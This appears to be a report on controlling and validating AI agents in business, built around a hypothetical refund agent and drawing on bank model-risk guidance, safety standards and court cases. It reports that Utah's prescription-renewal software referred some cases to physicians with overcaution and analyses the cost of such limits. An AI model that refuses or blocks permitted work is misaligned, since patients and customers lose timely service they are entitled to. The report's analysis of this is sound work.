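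In computer security, least privilege means giving each program only the access its job requires. The teams that Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed used several forms of it. One agent that investigates outages can read the live system but not change it, and reports its findings to engineers. Others write only to a test copy, where automatic checks run before any change reaches the live system. Some agents can use company systems only through a restricted set of commands, and one has the same access rights as the employee it is working for.

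At the retailer, the agent would send each payment request to a payment tool and never hold the bank login. Ordinary code in the tool would compare the sum with the cap and either pay or pass the request to staff. The cap has to apply to each order and each customer as well as each payment, or the agent could pay $300 in three parts. The agent should be able to read only the records of the customer who is logged in, so that it can't quote a stranger's order even if it mixes up two accounts with the same name. An engineer can verify these limits by reading and testing the code, without sampling thousands of conversations.

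An agent given an employee's access rights also needs limits on its speed and total spending. Companies set those rights for people who handle perhaps 20 cases an hour, and an agent can misuse them hundreds of times in a morning.

Caps can also replace evidence that would be expensive to collect. Suppose staff check 3,000 of the agent's payments and find no gross errors, meaning payments that the file plainly contradicts. The error rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, which is eight errors a day if the agent makes 8,000 payments a day. With a cap of $100, those errors would cost at most $800 a day. With a cap of $2,000, they could cost $16,000, and to lower that limit to $800 the retailer would have to check 60,000 payments without finding a gross error, which would take about 3,000 hours.

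Restricting an agent's permissions doesn't improve its judgement about a $40 claim, and it prevents only the misuse that somebody anticipated. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that outside testers found possible weaknesses when users deliberately tried to mislead the renewal software. The office was not very concerned, partly because hard stops prevent the software from dispensing controlled drugs.

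### The cost of holding back a good system

Every limit also blocks some decisions that the system would have got right. The renewal pilot offers a rare measurement of this. Fierce Healthcare reports that in the pilot's first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians considered 31% of those referrals, or about 9% of all cases, overly cautious. They agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the rest. The sample was small and the physicians were Doctronic's own, though the state has started an independent review.

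An unnecessary referral could cause a patient who is running out of tablets to miss doses. Even so, in a data sheet quoted by TechTarget, the state called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said it was in no hurry to reduce it. This caution seems right for the first few hundred patients, when nobody yet knows which referrals are unnecessary, but it becomes harder to defend as the evidence grows.

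The retailer can calculate what its caution costs. Suppose 500 of the day's payments are between $100 and $200 and average $140, and 2% of them are wrong. If staff have to approve them all, they stop about six wrong payments and save $840, but the reviews cost $2,500 and hold up about 15 customers who were owed the money. Staff time is better spent on the day's 100 payments above $1,000, five of which are wrong. Reviewing all 100 costs $500, and stopping three of the five wrong ones saves at least $3,000. A cap of $100 may be sensible in the agent's first month, but a retailer that keeps it for a year is paying for reviews of small payments that cost more than they save and delay customers' money.

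Companies rarely notice when a limit prevents a good decision, because error reports don't include it. The retailer can measure how often this happens by having the agent record what it would have decided on every request it must pass on, and hiding that answer from staff until they have decided. After a few weeks, the retailer would know how often the agent and staff agree on payments between $100 and $200, and senior staff could settle the cases where they differ. If the agent is right more often than staff, the retailer should raise the cap.

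## Validation, change control and responsibility

Validation is an independent check that a system is fit for its intended use. Test results apply only to the configuration that was tested, so engineers have long required anyone who changes a system to show again that it works. Change control determines how much of the validation to repeat. For a refund agent, changes include raising its payment cap, editing its instructions or giving it a new tool.

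### Evidence belongs to one configuration

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, requires engineers who modify safety software to work out what the change could affect, then return to an earlier stage of development and repeat the design and testing from there. US aviation rules class a change to an aircraft as minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, strength, reliability or anything else that matters for airworthiness, and as major otherwise. The HSE incidents and Knight Capital's losses show why such rules exist.

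Both procedures rely on someone being able to predict what a change will affect. In the retailer's rule-based program, a developer who edits the 30-day limit can find every line that uses it. Nobody can trace a change this way in a classifier. Retraining it on one more month of requests may adjust all its parameters, so new data about bicycles may change the scores for kettles. The size of an edit is also a poor guide to its effect, since one sentence telling the agent to be sympathetic to bereaved customers may change how it handles any message that mentions a relative.

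| Change | Who makes it | What it may alter | What to test again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The retailer's engineers | Any score | All types of request, and the review threshold |
| New instructions | Engineers or managers | Decisions, wording and the order of steps | All types of request, and the identity check |
| New tool | Engineers | What the agent is able to do | Permissions, repeated actions and tool failures |
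| New reference documents | The policy team, perhaps without telling engineers | Decisions under the new rule, and which documents the agent finds | Requests near the new rule, and a sample of the rest |
| Supplier's model update | The supplier | Everything above except permissions | Everything, including the confidence scores |

The change in the last row causes the most trouble, because the retailer may not know it has happened. Some of the teams that Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed had seen model upgrades break their agents' workflows. The retailer can ask for a fixed, dated version of the model, but suppliers eventually retire old versions, so this only postpones the change. The nightly test on 200 old requests is a partial safeguard, but if ten answers normally differ from one night to the next, an update that changes six more is hard to tell from ordinary variation.

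### A release in four steps

When engineers believe a new version of the agent is better, they can release it in four steps, each exposing faults that the earlier ones miss.

**1. A fixed test set.** The engineers run both versions on 2,000 past requests for which staff have settled the right answer. The old version gets 40 wrong and the new one 36. The new version corrects 14 of the old errors but introduces 10 others. Two equally good versions could easily differ by about five errors by chance, so a difference of four is no evidence of improvement. The ten new errors are still worth reading, because if they all concern orders in several parcels, the new version has a fault that the error totals don't show.

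A fixed test set misses failures on any kind of request it doesn't contain, and it goes out of date when the refund policy changes. Engineers who keep adjusting the agent until it passes will also end up fitting it to those 2,000 requests. A second set that they never see gives some protection against this.

**2. Running alongside.** The new version decides every live request with its payments switched off, while the old version continues to serve customers. Suppose they disagree on 300 of the day's 10,000 requests. Exactly one version is right in each disagreement, because the only choices are to pay or refuse. Where they agree, they are both right or both wrong, so the whole difference in their error counts comes from the 300 disagreements.

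Comparing two versions of a system takes much less work if staff judge only the decisions on which the versions disagree. If the new version is right in 165 of a day's 300 disagreements and the old one in the other 135, the new version makes 30 fewer errors a day, and its error rate is 1.7% instead of 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, staff would have to judge about 620 disagreements, which would arise in two days and take 31 hours to judge. Auditing a separate random sample of each version's decisions would require about 25,000 decisions from each, or 2,500 hours in total. Staff should not know which version gave which answer.

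Running a new version alongside the old one cannot reveal errors that the two versions share. It also cannot reveal double payments, because the new version makes no payments during the test. The test is less informative for an agent than for a classifier, because customers are answering only the old version's questions.

**3. A limited rollout.** The new version now handles 500 requests a day from a randomly chosen 5% of customers. The retailer should assign versions by customer rather than by request, so that a person who writes twice deals with the same version. Faults in payments and conversations can now appear, but they affect few people.

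After a week, the new version has made 3,500 decisions. If it causes a severe failure once in 10,000 decisions, there is a 70% chance that none has occurred yet, though after full release there would be about one a day. A week in October also includes no Christmas gifts, and results that depend on a returned item may take a month. Testing on 5% of the traffic does not show whether the payment service can handle the other 95%.

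**4. Rollback criteria.** Before the rollout, the retailer writes down what would end it. One payment to the wrong person's account might be enough. For ordinary errors, staff could audit 100 of the new version's decisions a day and withdraw the version if they find 21 or more errors in a week's 700 audited decisions. A version as good as the old one would fail this test about 5% of the time. A version with a 4% error rate would fail more than 90% of the time, but one with a 3% error rate would fail only about half the time.

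These criteria don't guarantee that a rollback is possible. Knight's attempt at one made its losses worse, and a retailer whose supplier has retired the old model can return only to the rule-based program.

### Bank rules for models

Banking has the most developed rules for validating models used in business. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance (SR 11-7 in the Federal Reserve's numbering). The agencies asked banks to validate models before use, review them at least once a year and validate material changes. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), also a bank regulator, adopted the guidance in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

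On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The table shows how its main ideas apply to the retailer's classifier.

| Idea | Meaning in the guidance | Refund classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Materiality | How much the business relies on the model's output, together with the model's purpose | It controls about $400,000 of payments a day |
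| Conceptual soundness | Whether the design, assumptions and choice of data stand up to criticism | Are past staff decisions a good definition of a valid claim? |
| Outcomes analysis | A comparison of outputs with what happened | Audited decisions and inspected returns |
| Ongoing monitoring | Whether the model still performs as products, clients and markets change | Gift claims after Christmas |
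| Effective challenge | Criticism by experts who have the skill, independence and standing to get a model changed | Someone outside the refund team who can delay a release |

The amount of work depends on how material the model is. A bank may only need to list an immaterial model and watch for signs that it is becoming important. The agencies also ask banks to consider risk across all their models, since several may rely on the same data or assumptions. If a bank urgently needs a model before validation is complete, sound practice is to tell users about its limitations and restrict or closely monitor its use.

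Conceptual soundness is the hardest of these to show for a learned system. A validator can criticise the economic theory behind a simple default model, but the retailer's classifier for broken crockery has no such theory behind it. The agencies allow for this by accepting interpretability measures, or benchmarking against other models, where these are more practical. Benchmarking is weak evidence if the other models learned from the same past decisions.

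The same principles apply to models from suppliers, even though a supplier may withhold its code, data or methods. The bank should still understand how the model works, have someone validate it, and monitor its results. In September 2026 the agencies and the credit-union regulator proposed new guidance on managing suppliers (Federal Reserve, *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026). In November they extended the comment period (Federal Reserve, *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026).

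SR 26-2 is not enforceable, and the agencies have promised not to criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They may still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. The new guidance also doesn't require a yearly review, so the frequency of validation depends on the model, its purpose and how often it changes. This suits a stable model better than an annual review would, but it gives validators no fixed date to cite when managers are in a hurry.

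### Agents and the bank guidance

A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance also excludes rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. If a bank used the retailer's systems, the guidance would cover the classifier but not the rule program or the agent. A lender that replaced its credit classifier with an agent would therefore have a system that is harder to test and no longer covered by the most detailed guidance.

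The footnote also says that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for whatever the guidance leaves out. In American Banker, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* makes the same point, while *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that bankers must sort out agentic AI by themselves. In April the agencies planned to publish a request for information "in the near future" about model risk in general and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. They do not appear to have published it by early December 2026.

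In November 2026 one of the three agencies, the OCC (2026), partly filled the gap by giving its examiners a framework for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. The framework mainly concerns generative and agentic systems and has 16 components, from permitted uses to internal audit. Under it, risk depends on the consequences of failure, how much authority the bank hands over and how closely people oversee the system, not on how advanced the technology is. A simple program that can start payments may therefore be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

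The OCC's supervisory framework treats change much as engineers do. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may document an agent's purpose, what it can access and what it can do before deployment, and again after a material change. The scope, frequency and independence of validation may depend on how fast the system changes, whether its answers vary, and whether a supplier updates it continuously. Banks may need to monitor rare, harmful events as well as average performance.

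All of this describes what a bank "may" do. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework creates no expectations for banks, which need not assess themselves against it. Even so, a bank that knows what examiners may ask will probably prepare answers. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, now have their own list of questions, documents and risk tiers.

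### Safety standards for learned components

Functional-safety standards cover equipment that protects people from harm, and they were slow to accept machine learning. IEC 61508's tables of techniques recommend against using artificial intelligence to correct faults in all but the least demanding safety software. A technical report from the international standards bodies, ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), takes a more open approach. It sorts AI technology into three classes:

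- Class I covers technology that engineers can assess with existing safety standards.
- Class II covers technology that doesn't fully meet those standards, but for which engineers can identify additional methods that make up the difference.
- Class III covers technology for which no such set of methods is known.

The report combines these classes with how the system uses the AI, because a model that makes safety decisions needs stronger evidence than one that engineers used only during design. It also describes architectures in which a conventional function keeps the learned component within safe limits, much like the Simplex design. As a technical report, it offers guidance but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC have been working on a specification, TS 22440, that would set them.

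This approach requires a precise specification of correct behaviour and a conventional function that can recognise a wrong decision, both discussed in the refund example, as well as evidence of how developers built the component. All three are usually unavailable for a machine-learning model used in business. A retailer that rents a language model cannot trace the model's behaviour to written requirements, and the supplier probably couldn't either.

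The refund agent also falls far short of the numerical targets in IEC 61508. For a function in continuous use, the standard's least demanding level requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. The agent makes five wrongful payments above $1,000 a day. If each counted as a dangerous failure, its failure rate would be about 20,000 times the limit. Refunds shouldn't be held to a standard meant to prevent injuries, but the comparison shows why a firm shouldn't describe a business agent as "safety-certified" just because its supplier follows such standards elsewhere.

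### Who answers for a mistake

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. The reply linked to another page of the website that ruled out claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or about C$812 with interest and fees.

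Air Canada argued, as the tribunal understood it, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot, and that customers don't have to check one part of the site against another. It also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

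The decision does not bind other courts, and it concerns a false statement rather than an action such as a payment. Its reasoning still fits the retailer closely, because a customer deals with the retailer and cannot know which supplier, model or employee caused a mistake.

Suppliers may also be held responsible. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California ruled in July 2024 that a rejected job applicant could pursue discrimination claims against Workday, whose software many employers use to screen applications. The court accepted that Workday could legally be the employers' agent, because they had allegedly handed their traditional job of rejecting candidates to its software. In May 2025 it provisionally allowed the age-discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants. Neither ruling found that the software discriminated, but they suggest that a supplier whose product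 makes the decision is more exposed to liability than one that sells a general tool.

Suppose a supplier updates its model without notice, and the refund agent starts refusing valid claims for bundled orders. The retailer has no nightly test that would reveal the change. A reviewer with 29 seconds per case approves the refusal of a $900 claim. On the reasoning in *Moffatt*, the customer can seek the money from the retailer. Whether the retailer can recover it from the supplier depends largely on their contract, which should therefore require the supplier to give notice of updates, keep the old version available for a fixed period and bear a share of the losses from unannounced changes.

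The reviewer is the easiest person to blame, because the reviewer's name is on the decision. Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher who studied automation accidents, calls this a "moral crumple zone", in which a person absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled. Employers generally answer to customers for mistakes that employees make at work. Within the company, responsibility should follow control, so whoever set the 29-second workload should bear more of it than the reviewer. The retailer can establish afterwards who had control if its action log also records who released each version and what the reviewer saw.

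### Strict or proportionate rules

Bank regulators have mostly chosen proportionate rules, which demand more where more is at stake. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wants lighter oversight of low-risk AI, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Bowman*. The American Bankers Association called the April guidance "necessary, practical and actionable", according to the ABA Banking Journal (2026). Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools they can use.

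The time needed for testing supports this view. Running a new version alongside the old one takes the retailer's staff about 31 hours, and auditing a week of limited rollout takes another 35. If a rule required both for every change and the retailer edited its instructions weekly, the checks would take about 3,400 hours a year. The retailer would probably save up its edits and release them together, which would delay repairs and make it harder to tell which edit caused a fault. Detailed rules can also go out of date, which is roughly why the agencies left agents out.

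State attorneys general have urged Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, warning that AI threatens the financial system (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). Regulators are also increasing their scrutiny of banks' AI, according to six people cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). American Banker cites a 978% rise in US lawsuits related to generative AI between 2021 and 2025, though so few companies used the technology in 2021 that almost any later figure would look like a large increase.

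A better argument for strict rules is that proportionate rules let a firm judge how material its own models are, and the team that wants to release a model benefits from calling it unimportant. Optional checks also tend to shrink under pressure, as human review did at the software company that He and colleagues followed. If many banks rent the same model, each may reasonably judge its own use minor, even though one faulty update would affect them all.

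A company's incentive to test its model depends largely on who bears the losses from mistakes. The retailer loses money on every wrongful refund, so it has good reason to test for them without a regulator. It has less reason to look for wrongful refusals, because the customer bears those losses. A lender has even less reason, because rejected applicants rarely learn that the model was wrong. For credit and hiring, there is therefore a strong case for a few binding duties: a record of every version, a test before each material change, an independent person who can stop a release, and a regular audit of refusals. The amount of testing can still vary with the stakes, provided that someone outside the team releasing the model decides which changes are material.
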